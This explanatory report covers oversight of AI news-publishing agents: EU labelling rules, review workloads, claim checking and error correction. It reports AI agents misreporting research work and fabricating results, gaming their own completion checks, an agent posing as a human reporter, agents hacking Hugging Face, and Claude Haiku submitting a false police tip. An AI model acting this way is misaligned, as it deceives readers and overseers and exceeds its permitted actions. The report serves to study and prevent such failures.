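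The Commission wants readers to be able to find the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility. A job title can replace a person's name, and the details can appear in a site's terms and conditions. The AI label has to be noticeable at the start of the text instead, because few people read terms of use. For an agent, it would be better to put the contact details beside the label too, since a reader who has just found a false statement needs both.

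### The dates and the code of practice

Operators have had to label such text since August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market got until December 2, but Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that this extension covered only the machine-readable marks that developers add. It has now expired too. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

The guidelines took slightly longer. The European Commission (2026) approved their content on July 20 but postponed their formal adoption and application until every language version was ready. The web page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) now includes the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

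A voluntary code of practice, published on June 10, gives operators a standard way to comply. Signatories use an EU-designed icon or an equivalent label and place it where people will notice it immediately. They also commit to having a policy for human review before publication and someone with editorial responsibility, according to Munch (2026) in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. News publishers that qualify as media services under EU law can rely on their existing editorial procedures. The European Commission says about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July.

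Signing the code makes it easier to demonstrate compliance, because the Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted it as adequate. An operator who doesn't sign has to persuade the national authorities that another method works. But signing doesn't guarantee compliance, as the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) points out, and it is unclear who would be liable when somebody strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it across other sites. Text raises a similar problem, since anyone can copy it without the label.

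### RuntimeWire's account of itself

RuntimeWire has published unusually detailed figures on its own operation, so it is a good case for examining what review means. Merket told Kahn that his responsibility begins before an article exists, when he builds the system, sets its standards and decides what it may publish automatically. If a story is wrong or unfair, he said, "it is my problem to fix". He clearly accepts editorial responsibility, but that does not establish whether a person reviews the articles.

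The site's early descriptions suggested that a person did. When RuntimeWire launched in May 2026, it had "a human editor making the final call", according to an email from Merket that Ingram quotes. In August its ethics page still promised that "the pipeline starts and ends with people", as reported in Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*

That month the site beat Wired by three hours in reporting new details of how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Merket found a live transcript of a conference talk, judged it newsworthy and gave it to his agents. The first version of the story was online about six minutes later. Ingram puts the story at 1,500 words, which most people would need about six minutes to read, and the agents used some of that time to research and write. The first version may have been shorter, but Merket still had little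 time to check its facts. He made a real editorial decision when he chose to pursue the story, but the Commission's test concerns the text the agents produced.

RuntimeWire reported publishing 1,475 articles in October 2026, about 48 a day. It published 466 of them automatically. It also reported 608 articles for which its logs record a user account triggering publication. If the two groups do not overlap, 401 articles belong to neither, and the totals don't show how those were published.

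RuntimeWire itself warns that these numbers do not prove that anyone read the final copy. A publication event records that an account gave the command, but not whether the person using it had opened the article, how long they spent on it or what they checked. The logs could look much the same whether an editor read every line or just tapped "publish" on a phone. Merket told Wired that he once ran the whole site by text message while camping in Big Bend National Park in Texas, and published more than 80 articles that week.

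One person could have reviewed the 608 articles, which at ten minutes each would take a little over three hours a day. Reviewing all 1,475 would take about eight hours a day, every day of the month, which is less plausible for someone who also runs the company. The automatic articles plainly fail the Commission's test, because automated review does not count, however good it is. The software's checks are strict in one sense, since Merket says that in its first 11 weeks the site published only 2.3 percent of the stories its system wrote. RuntimeWire is an American site, so the duty applies only if Merket foresees European readers, which seems likely for a publication about the technology industry.

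RuntimeWire also describes what people and software did on each article. This is more useful than the monthly totals to someone judging a particular story, and many newspapers offer nothing like it. To show that someone reviewed the article, though, the description would need to record who read which version, what they checked and whether the text changed afterwards. A smaller problem is that readers normally take a byline to mean authorship, while Merket uses it to show who is responsible. He could avoid the ambiguity by putting "Responsible editor" before his name on every story.

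### How readers respond to labels

Readers seem to trust a publisher somewhat less when it labels articles as AI-produced. Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon (2025), in *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, showed about 1,500 Americans news articles that AI had produced, with or without a label saying so. People who saw the label trusted the news less, even though they did not rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. The drop was mainly among people who already trusted the news more and knew more about journalism. It largely disappeared when the articles also listed the sources the AI had used.

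Readers' assumptions may be part of the explanation. In an earlier pair of experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) put "AI-generated" labels on headlines. The labels made people think the headlines were less accurate, even when they were true or written by people. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Altay and Gilardi traced the effect to an assumption that AI had written everything without supervision.

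That assumption is wrong for a story that an editor has checked, but roughly right for stories that need a label under Article 50, because reviewed text is exempt. The European label therefore partly indicates that nobody adequately checked the story, even though its wording may mention only AI, and readers may be right to trust a labelled story less.

More detailed disclosure does not necessarily restore trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Pooja Prajod and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people political and lifestyle stories with no disclosure, one line about AI use, or a detailed account of it. Trust scores and willingness to subscribe fell only with the detailed account. People checked sources more often with either kind of disclosure, and most often with the detailed one. About two-thirds still said they preferred the detail. With 40 participants, the study could easily have missed a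 small loss of trust from the single line. The extra source-checking is encouraging, because publishers should want readers to check the sources of unreviewed stories.

A label is also poor protection against a persuasive falsehood. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. They told some that an AI had written the arguments, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The arguments moved opinions by almost ten points on a 100-point scale. More than nine in ten of the people given a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far the arguments moved readers or how accurate readers thought they were. The result may not carry over completely from policy arguments to news reports, but an operator should still not expect a label to make up for weak checking.

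Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments, mostly about work and study, and found that people trusted someone less after that person admitted using AI, and less still when somebody else revealed it. This loss of trust gives operators a motive to leave the label off, but doing so risks a greater loss of trust if someone else reveals the AI use, in addition to the fines.

These results support putting a short line at the top that states what the machine did and what a person did, with a list of sources and a link to the details. "AI-assisted" is too vague, because it could describe an article that AI only spell-checked or one that no person has seen. For an article published automatically, an operator could write: "An AI agent wrote and published this article. No person read it first. Tell [name and address] about errors." For a reviewed article, the line could be: "An AI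 system drafted this article. [Name] checked the facts and approved this version."

The publishing software should use each article's record to choose between these lines. A single sentence for the whole site will be false for some articles. For example, "starts and ends with people" would have been false for the 466 articles that RuntimeWire published automatically in October.

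## Checking claims and showing sources before publication

To make articles accurate, an operator needs to run checks before publication, because a label can only warn readers that no person checked an article. These checks work best on single claims rather than whole articles.

Suppose an agent writes that a town council voted 5–2 on Tuesday to close a library, and that the mayor called this "a painful choice". The sentence contains at least five claims: that the council voted, how the vote split, which day it was, what the council decided and what the mayor said. The minutes might support the first four but not mention the mayor. If the agent only put a link to the minutes at the end of the sentence, readers couldn't tell that the quote was unsupported without checking the minutes themselves.

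The software splits the draft into claims, including any in the headline and captions. It then looks for a passage that supports each claim and saves a copy, because web pages change. The passage has to support the claim as firmly as the draft states it. A police statement that officers suspect someone of theft does not support a sentence calling that person a thief.

Quotations are the easiest part to check. An ordinary program can compare each one with the saved original and reject anything that differs by more than punctuation. This would have caught the invented sentences in the Ars Technica story. The trouble there began when a tool refused to process the blog post, so the program should also hold any item whose original it can't open. The program should also record when and to whom the person spoke, because an old remark can look like a new interview.

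For each name, the software checks the spelling, job title and place against the source, which also helps to avoid confusing two people with the same name. For each number, it checks the value, unit, date and what the number measures. It should hold back wildly implausible figures even when they match the source. AP's false Netflix story, for example, matched its supplier's data.

The software then publishes the item if every claim has passed and the operator allows that kind of item to go out without human review. It holds the item for a person if a claim has failed or the subject is sensitive, and discards it if there is no source for the main point. The agent may rewrite a failed draft, but the new version has to go through every check again. After two or three attempts, a person should look at it, because an agent that can retry forever will probably get a draft past the checker eventually,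 whether or not the draft is accurate.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Some of the best evidence on these checks comes from agents that write research papers, because they leave files that other people can compare with the text. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a team led from Carnegie Mellon University asked ten scientists, mostly current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The team gave 15 of these projects to nine leading AI agents, along with the original papers, code and data. The agents had to run the experiments and write up the results, with no time limit. Of the 135 papers they produced, 114 failed an integrity check.

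The most common defects, which often occurred together, were papers that did not match their own code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and claims to have done work that the agent had not done (68). Outright cheating was rarer, and only two papers presented results as computed when the agent had typed them into the code. Six of the nine agents produced no paper that passed. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing.

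The agents also checked their own work too leniently in 58 of the 64 runs whose logs the researchers read. In one run, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to confirm that it had completed all its experiments. The program took its list of experiments from the software that launched them, not from the original plan, so it reported 41 out of 41 complete even though four planned experiments had never been scheduled. A publishing agent could make the same mistake by checking an incomplete list of its claims, so the checker should extract the claims from the finished text.

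The figure of 114 depends on a strict standard and an AI judge. A paper failed if it missed any item on the integrity checklist, although six agents would still have had no passes with a 90 percent threshold. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which also ranked first. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed 12, compared with the original judge's six. Claude still put OpenAI's agents well ahead, so favouritism probably doesn't explain their lead, though 30 papers is a small sample.

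Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked by hand a sample of 211 reported results from 18 of the papers and found that 53 lacked support. Only six of the 53 were missing from the agents' files. The other 47 were in the files but referred to something other than what the paper claimed. In one case, an agent credited its new method with the score of the method it was meant to improve on. In another, an agent reported 1.57 as a measure of computing overhead, when the 1.57 in its files was the number of seconds a step had taken.

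Searching the files for a reported number is an unreliable way to check it. In the researchers' tests, that search accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers. The researchers wrote a stricter program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the file. For a reported entropy of 0.8749 bits, the program found a matching value labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and approved the claim. A reported result of 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the program did not approve the claim. The program also tries slightly altered values and withholds approval if any of them fits as well as the reported one.

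This program approved 85 numbers, and people judged 78 of them to be sound. But it approved only about a quarter of all the results, and most of the rest were sound too. An AI model given the same evidence accepted 95 percent of the sound numbers, but it also accepted 36 percent of the unsupported ones, compared with 13 percent for the program. In the final tests, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were sound. It would be sensible to let the program approve what it can and have the model sort the rest for a person to review. A person should check results marked "not verified" rather than treat them as false, because many of them are sound.

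News is harder than research to check automatically in one respect, because a council's minutes don't have tidy labels for a program to match. But a short article has far fewer numbers to check than a scientific paper.

Checking claims one by one also misses what the agent left out. In the Carnegie Mellon paper *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) list a poor choice of benchmarks among the ways that AI research systems can go wrong. Every number in a paper may be accurate even if the benchmarks were poorly chosen. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that AI agents ignored evidence at least once in 68 percent of 619 scientific reasoning tasks. An operator can partly guard against such omissions by having the checker search for sources that contradict the main claim as well as sources that support it.

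### What goes into the source record

The results of these checks belong in a source record, which links each factual claim to the document or person it came from. For the library vote, an entry would contain the published sentence, the title and address of the minutes, the passage with the vote, the time the software saved it, and the result of each comparison. The record should also include the model and instructions that produced the article, every published version, and the name of anyone who approved the article or overrode a warning.

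Readers need only part of this, preferably beside the claim.

| | What readers should see | What the operator should keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Title, publisher, date and link | Names and contact details of confidential sources |
| Evidence | A short extract | Full saved copies, interview notes and private messages |
| Origin | Whether it was a document, an interview, another news report or AI output | Anything that would reveal a confidential source |
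| Checking | What the software compared and what a person checked | Passwords, security settings and internal comments |

Hiding the column that names confidential sources doesn't protect them enough, because an agent that knows a source's name can put it in a draft, and the company running the model may receive it too. The safest arrangement is to give the agent a code such as "Source A" and have an editor keep the name elsewhere. The agent then can't verify what Source A said, so that editor has to check any claim that depends on Source A.

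A claim that rests on another AI's output needs its own label. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, follows the Associated Press's standard of treating anything from a generative AI tool as unvetted source material. An agent that gets a fact from a chatbot should therefore find the original document, check the fact against it and cite the document. If the agent can't find one, an editor should review the claim before publication. If the editor decides to publish it anyway, they could add: "This figure comes from an AI-generated summary. We could not find the original source."

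The record should also mark whether AI produced the source, as "yes", "no" or "unknown". Two sites run by agents may repeat the same chatbot's mistake and look like independent confirmation. Many sources will be marked "unknown", and an agent should not count several such sources as corroboration unless it can trace them to separate evidence.

### What may go out unread

In the Mediahuis trial, a person reviews each story and publishes it. Tobitt's *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out 'first-line' news reporting* describes the process as Ana Jakimovska, the company's head of AI strategy, presented it in London in February 2026. The agents work from a large database of sources, including parliaments, news agencies and politicians' social media accounts. Some agents write and check the stories, one picks subjects that suit each newspaper, and another finds pictures. Mediahuis wants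 to free its 2,000 journalists for original reporting. Jakimovska called the results very encouraging, but the article doesn't give error rates or the time the person spends on each story.

The person checking the draft still has work to do even if every agent performs well. A politician's post is good evidence that the politician made a claim but not that the claim is true, and a draft can easily state the claim as fact.

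At Mediahuis people check each story, but Poynter's template policy lets some AI output, such as chatbot replies, go out unread. The newsroom has to train these tools on verified material. For tools such as chatbots and newsletter summaries, it also promises to test for accuracy and fairness and to build in a way to turn them off.

Checking the tool instead of each output makes sense for chatbot replies, because reviewing each one first would make the reader wait. It also suited Wordsmith, which used fixed phrases, but it is weaker for an agent that can write anything on any subject. The template leaves each newsroom to decide which other outputs are safe enough to publish without review.

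How much checking a claim needs usually depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easy it is to tell from the source whether the claim is true. Mistakes are likely to do the most harm in claims about named people, especially accusations, and in claims about health, elections and markets, where readers may act on a mistake before anyone corrects it.

| | The source settles the claim | The source needs interpreting |
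|---|---|---|
| **A mistake would do little harm** | Publish unread and check a sample (a library's new opening hours) | Attribute the view to someone or hold the item (why a festival drew a smaller crowd) |
| **A mistake could do serious harm** | A person compares the claim with the source (polling station hours) | A person with relevant knowledge reads everything, or the operator discards it (whether a mayor took a bribe) |

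An item's riskiest claim should determine how the whole item is handled. A routine football report, for example, needs stricter checks if it says a player failed a drug test. Fixed rules should sort items by risk as far as possible, because a model that gets a claim wrong may also misjudge its risk. A rule requiring a person to review any post that criticises a named private individual would have stopped MJ Rathbun's attack from being published unread.

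AP's earnings stories are a fair objection to this scheme, because they can move markets and AP published most of them without anyone reading them first. But the format was very narrow, and people had checked all of the early stories. An operator could reasonably relax the rule for another format that narrow after checking its early stories in the same way.

### Acutus

The news site Acutus had an elaborate automated review, and whoever ran the site seems to have largely ignored it.

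In April 2026 a reporter named Michael Chen at The Wire by Acutus emailed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen offered only a written Q&A, and the article already had a title. Chen had also written in February to a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, according to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which investigates AI companies. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, published on April 24 in the Midas Project's Model Republic, Johnston reports finding no trace of a Michael Chen at Acutus.

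Acutus had opened on December 29, 2025, and described its work as independent reporting. It had published 94 articles, with no bylines or named editors. Johnston ran them all through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It classed 69 percent as entirely AI-written, 28 percent as partly AI-written and three articles as human-written. Such detectors can be wrong, but the site's code also suggested that AI was writing the articles.

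The code for the site's editing screen, which every visitor's browser downloaded, includes a "Generate Story Draft" button, a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask, and references to a "reporter agent". Johnston inferred from this strong evidence that Chen was almost certainly the agent. At least one expert seems to have been fooled. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, wrote on LinkedIn that he had shared his thoughts with Acutus, which he called the work of independent journalists.

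A public data feed also exposed the review record for each article. Software had scored the articles out of 100 for AP style, accuracy of quotations, verification of sources and a category named only "acutus", and had given each a fact-checking status. It also flagged problems and proposed corrections, and the record shows when each problem was marked resolved. The median time between the first and last resolved problem was 44 seconds, and Acutus published the article a median of 10 seconds later. The software gave 42 of the 94 articles an overall status of "needs_revision", but Acutus still published them.

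The 44 seconds may not cover the whole review, because a person could have read the article before resolving the first problem. Johnston also only presumes that a person was resolving the problems. Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* gives 44 seconds as the time for the entire review. As in the AI-written research papers, the number is real but attached to slightly the wrong thing. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* repeats the timing correctly but adds a letter to Chen's email address, an error that a comparison with Johnston's article would have caught.

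The 42 articles marked as needing revision are more damaging. Some of the warnings may have been about style rather than facts, but an operator who considers a warning trivial should have to record their name and reason before publishing despite it. A commenter on Johnston's article also said that Acutus did not correct errors about PauseAI after hearing about them.

The feed also revealed sources. It listed "PhRMA statements", from the American drug industry's trade group, as a source for an article attacking the companies that manage prescription drug benefits. The published article quoted nobody from PhRMA. Readers should have been able to see that source from the start. If the list had named a whistleblower instead, that person could have lost their job because of the leak.

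The code doesn't show who paid for Acutus. Johnston infers from a chain of connections that Novus Public Affairs, a public relations firm, appears to operate the site and that Leading the Future, a super PAC, may be using it to push its agenda. A super PAC is a fund that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections independently of candidates. Leading the Future's main backers are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Only four posts on X linked to Acutus, and Novus's president, Patrick Hynes, wrote or shared two of them. Acutus also quoted Hynes as a source, and many of its articles suited Novus's clients, which include PhRMA. Another client is Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future.

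The articles suggest a connection to Hynes because they match his firm's client list on subjects that otherwise have little in common. The evidence for a connection to OpenAI is much weaker. Targeted Victory could have hired Novus for something else, and money from OpenAI's president is not the same as money from OpenAI. Johnston's article cites no payment or contract and includes no response from Hynes or Novus. Landymore called the links to OpenAI circumstantial and received no reply from the company before publication. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* reports that OpenAI and Leading the Future have since distanced themselves from the site, and that Acutus published nothing new after the investigation.

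On May 4 the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, dropped Johnston's "may" and wrote that the Midas Project's research had exposed Leading the Future as being behind the site. An agent that used this press release as its source would find support for stating the connection as fact, which the original investigation never did. To catch the change, the agent would have to trace the claim back to Johnston's article. Acutus's own claims could have spread in the same way, since the site offered its stories free to other publishers and its settings allowed AI crawlers.

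### Whether a person can keep up

An operator who takes warnings seriously will hold many articles, and somebody has to read them. Suppose an agent produces 1,500 items a month, about as many as RuntimeWire published in October, and 5 percent of them contain an error. Suppose also that the checker catches 80 percent of the items with errors but wrongly holds 10 percent of the sound ones.

| | Produced | Published unread | Held for a person |
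|---|---|---|---|
| Items with an error | 75 | 15 | 60 |
| Sound items | 1,425 | about 1,282 | about 143 |
| All items | 1,500 | about 1,297 | about 203 |

At this volume, one editor could review the held items alongside other work if the checker is as good as assumed. At ten minutes each, the held items would take about 34 hours a month, or less than two hours per working day. Reading all 1,500 items would take 250 hours a month.

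The checker may not be accurate enough to hold only 10 percent of sound items for the editor. If each item contains ten claims, staying within that limit means wrongly flagging no more than about 1 percent of sound claims. The AI model that Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested rejected about 5 percent of sound numbers. If it made that mistake independently on each of ten claims, it would hold about 40 percent of sound items, and the editor would need about 105 hours a month to review held items.

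The 5 percent error rate is also an assumption, and studies of news and of AI answers have often found higher rates. If 10 percent of items had errors, the number of items with errors published unread would double to 30, but the editor's work would rise only from 34 hours to about 42. Most of that work comes from false alarms, so a manageable workload doesn't mean that few errors are being published.

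Those false alarms can also turn the review into a formality. Seven in ten of the held items are sound, so the editor soon learns that "publish" is usually the right choice. An editor who spent one minute on each item would finish the month's reviews in less than three and a half hours. If the editor missed half the errors, 30 of the 60 would be published, in addition to the 15 that the checker missed.

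An operator can test how carefully an editor reviews items by adding some with known errors to the queue, counting how many the editor catches, and keeping the missed ones from being published. The operator can also check how often the editor rejects or changes items. If about three in ten held items contain errors, an editor who approves nearly everything without changes is probably not reading closely.

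Sampling the items that went out unread is useful but finds few errors. Indicator typically checks at least 10 percent of the data it analyses with AI. Here, a 10 percent sample would take another 22 hours and find one or two of the 15 errors on average. About one month in five, it would find none. Over several months, though, sampling would show whether the assumed error rate was realistic.

The editor's time does more good on the riskiest items. If a tenth of the output involved accusations, health and similar subjects, reading that whole tenth would bring the total to about 55 hours, allowing for the items the checker would already have held. That is about a third of a full-time job, though a serious accusation will need much more than ten minutes. Most of the errors that still went out unread would then be about things like library opening hours.

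The software should never release a held item just because nobody reviewed it in time. If the backlog keeps growing, the operator should have the agent write fewer articles.

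## Finding errors after publication

An agent that publishes enough items will publish some false ones, however good its checks are, and the operator then has to find them. Readers and the people an item is about may report errors. The operator can also recheck claims when a source changes and reread a random sample of published items. Outside investigators sometimes find errors that everyone else missed.

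Reader reports cost the operator almost nothing. They work well for mistakes about a person, because that person knows their own age and job title. But they depend on somebody reading the item, recognising the mistake and writing in. An agent that writes dozens of local stories a day probably has few close readers for most of them, so a wrong figure for a reservoir's water level could go uncorrected for years.

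Software can use the source record to re-check published claims. It revisits each source on a schedule, compares the passage behind each claim with the saved copy and alerts the operator if the passage has changed or disappeared. For an agent covering research, it can also look up cited papers in Retraction Watch's free database of withdrawn papers. Re-checking will not reveal that the agent misread a source, because the source stays the same, and software cannot revisit an interview. A changed source does not always mean the story was wrong. If the town council votes in March to keep the library open, a February story about its closure needs an update rather than a correction, because it was right when it appeared.

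Only random sampling lets an operator estimate how many errors there are in items that nobody has questioned. Wang and colleagues used it to test their own search for incidents involving AI agents, which had left out 2,775 records in two public databases. They screened a random sample of 280 of these records and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the rest were similar, the search missed about 230 incidents, give or take 90, so the 695 it found were roughly three-quarters of the total.

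Sampling often misses rare errors, even serious ones. If an operator re-reads 100 items and finds nothing wrong, the agent's error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. For an agent that publishes 1,500 items a month, that would be about 45 items with errors each month.

Outside investigators can check a suspicion across many sites, as Johnston did with Acutus, and they have no reason to protect the operator. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, and others searched the web for traces of agents that seemed to come from OpenAI. On a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, they found that agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July 2026, leaving links to help each other with tasks. OpenAI had given details only of its agents' attack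 on Hugging Face. But outsiders normally see only public traces, so these researchers had to infer who built the agents. Outsiders also tend to investigate large companies and strange behaviour, so they may never look into a small operator's ordinary mistakes.

### How many errors newspapers correct

Human newsrooms find and correct far fewer of their errors than their editors tend to think. Much of the evidence comes from Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon. Maier and Philip Meyer asked the sources of stories in 22 American newspapers to mark any errors. The sources found at least one in more than 59 percent of local news and feature stories, Maier writes in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*. That was among the highest rates in seven decades of such research, though Craig Silverman, who tracks corrections, told Poynter (2007) that studies since 1936 suggested a range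 of 40 to 60 percent.

In a follow-up study, Maier counted the corrections. According to Slate, researchers clipped 3,600 locally produced stories from ten newspapers, leaving out sports, opinion and reviews, and surveyed one main source for each. About 69 percent of the sources replied, and they reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, about half of the stories that got a reply. The newspapers had published corrections for 23 of the 1,220, slightly under 2 percent. No newspaper corrected more than 4.2 percent of its flawed stories.

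Part of the reason is that only about one in ten sources told the newspaper about the errors they had found. Many of the errors seemed too small to report, but sources also doubted that a correction would help, and some feared reprisals from the newspaper. Of the 130 sources who said they had asked for a correction, four got one. The other 19 corrections were for stories whose surveyed source had not complained, so the newspapers must have learned of those errors in some other way.

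Maier relied on sources to identify errors, and a source may misremember an event or dislike an accurate account of it. But each source could judge only the parts of the story they knew about, so the survey will also have missed errors. Most of the errors it found were minor, such as a wrong age or title, and the stories are about 20 years old. These limitations don't explain why 126 of 130 requests failed.

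An operator could copy Maier's survey by emailing someone named in each of a random sample of items and asking whether anything is wrong. More than two-thirds of the news sources Maier surveyed responded, although only about a tenth of those who found errors had contacted the newspaper themselves. The person emailed might catch an error in the original document, which comparing the item with the source record would not reveal.

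### Why figures for AI assistants are not comparable

In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news and graded about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems in 31 percent of answers, such as missing or misleading attributions. Twenty percent had major problems with accuracy, including invented details and out-of-date information.

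The 45 percent isn't comparable to Maier's 59 percent, so the two figures don't show that the assistants did better than newspapers. The EBU and BBC counted only significant problems, while most of the errors in Maier's corrections study were small. They also counted bad sourcing and missing context, which that study left out because it covered only hard factual errors. Journalists graded the assistants' answers, whereas Maier relied on people with firsthand knowledge of the events, who can spot mistakes that a journalist would miss.

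The material also differed, since Maier's newspapers had chosen what to report and had time to edit it, while the assistants had to give immediate answers to whatever the journalists asked. It would be most useful to compare the 20 percent of the assistants' answers that had major accuracy problems with the share of newspaper stories that had major factual errors, but Maier's overall figures do not separate out major errors.

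Neither study tested a publishing agent, which can check a draft before anyone sees it. The assistants they tested date from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since. An operator therefore has to measure its own agent's error rate.

### Estimating the errors nobody has found

Two checks of the same items can give a rough idea of how many errors remain. Biologists use this method to count animals. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

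Suppose two checkers separately read the same 1,000 articles. The first finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, of which 12 are also on the first checker's list. The second checker therefore caught 12 of the first checker's 30 errors, or 40 percent. If the two work independently, the second should have caught about 40 percent of all the errors as well. Since 24 is 40 percent of 60, the estimated total is 60:

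30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Together the checkers found 42 different errors (30 + 24 − 12), which leaves an estimated 18 that neither saw.

The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are so small. A standard 95 percent range for the total is about 42 to 75, so the number of unseen errors could be between almost none and about 33. Somebody also has to confirm each error before counting it. If six of the first checker's 30 were false alarms that the second had not flagged, the estimate would fall to 48.

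The bigger weakness is that the formula assumes the checkers are independent. Two checkers built on similar models will probably find the same errors easy. If they had shared 18 errors instead of 12, the formula would give a total of 40, with only four unseen. Both checkers may also miss the same kinds of error. Suppose neither can tell when an article has confused two people with the same name, and the 1,000 articles contain 40 such mistakes on top of the original 60. Neither checker would find any of the 40, so the estimate would still be 60 when the true total is 100.

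Models from different companies can still miss the same errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared many models' answers to the same test questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Pairing a model with a person who has not seen its results would be better, but both may still overlook a well-written falsehood, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. The estimate would instead be too high if one checker looked mainly at numbers and the other at quotations, because they would find few of the same errors.

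Of the two databases that Wang and colleagues searched, one had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, with six in both. The formula gives a total of about 53, including 23 that are in neither database. But both databases draw on media reports, so an incident that no reporter covered is likely missing from both, and the true number is probably higher.

Both checkers will also miss anything outside the list they were given. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the AI company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases where its Claude models had broken into real systems, and found three. It had overlooked another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator. The operator of a publishing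 agent should build the list from the site's publication log, so that it includes deleted articles, social media posts and newsletters.

### The false murder tip

Some of what agents send out never appears in public. In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which the Philadelphia police launched to gather tips about unsolved homicides, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The model filled in and submitted the tip form at 11:27 p.m. on July 18.

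*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. The model had seen nobody. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description of the killer, and the model left the name and contact fields empty.

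This was a submission to an authority, not an article, so the public could not read it and report errors in it. A correction on Anthropic's website would not have reached a detective working from it. But publishing agents also send private messages, such as emails to sources and records requests to agencies, and errors in those are just as hard for outsiders to find.

*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that police learned of Claude's false tip only when Anthropic told them. They then found it in their website's records, which showed that it had gone to spam and that nobody had forwarded it to homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why it went to spam.

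Anthropic told the police it had discovered the tip on September 28, which was 72 days after the model sent it. The police say Anthropic notified them on October 7, but Anthropic's report gives the date as October 8, when the two sides met. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

Nearly all of the delay came before the error was discovered, but the nine days between discovery and notification are harder to excuse. Anthropic said it shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. Any detectives pursuing the tip would have needed a phone call on September 28 more than a finished review. An operator who finds that someone else has received a false statement should warn the recipient before working out the cause.

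Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the case under "submitting a sensitive form on a real website" and says that the incidents it describes had minimal real-world impact. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That may well be right, but the police could not have known this from the form.

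An operator can guard against this by logging every message the agent sends, not just what it publishes, and including those messages in the random sample. The software should hold any message to the police, courts or regulators until a person approves it.

### A channel for reports

The contact details beside each article's AI label should include a link to an error form. The form can fill in the article's address and version automatically, since the text may change later. It should ask which words are wrong, what the right information is, how the person knows, and whether the article is about them or someone they represent. A name and email address should be optional for most reports, and nobody should need an account.

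Anyone who reports an error and leaves an address should get a case number and, later, a decision with a reason. In 2009 The Washington Post's ombudsman, Andy Alexander, found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few dating back to 2004. Alexander wrote that for some readers, asking for a correction was like sending it into a "black hole". The Post cut the backlog after calling in 30 editors and other staff for remedial training.

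No accepted standard sets response times for publishing agents. Redazione Zero's 48 hours is reasonable for most errors but too slow for a false accusation or a wrong polling place on election day. An operator could start with these limits:

| What the report is about | A person reads it within | What the software does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Accusations, health, safety, voting or markets | Four hours, day or night | Stops the agent repeating the claim in new items |
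| Any other fact | 48 hours | Checks the claim against the saved source again |
| Spelling and broken links | One week | Fixes the mistake if the source confirms it, and logs the change |

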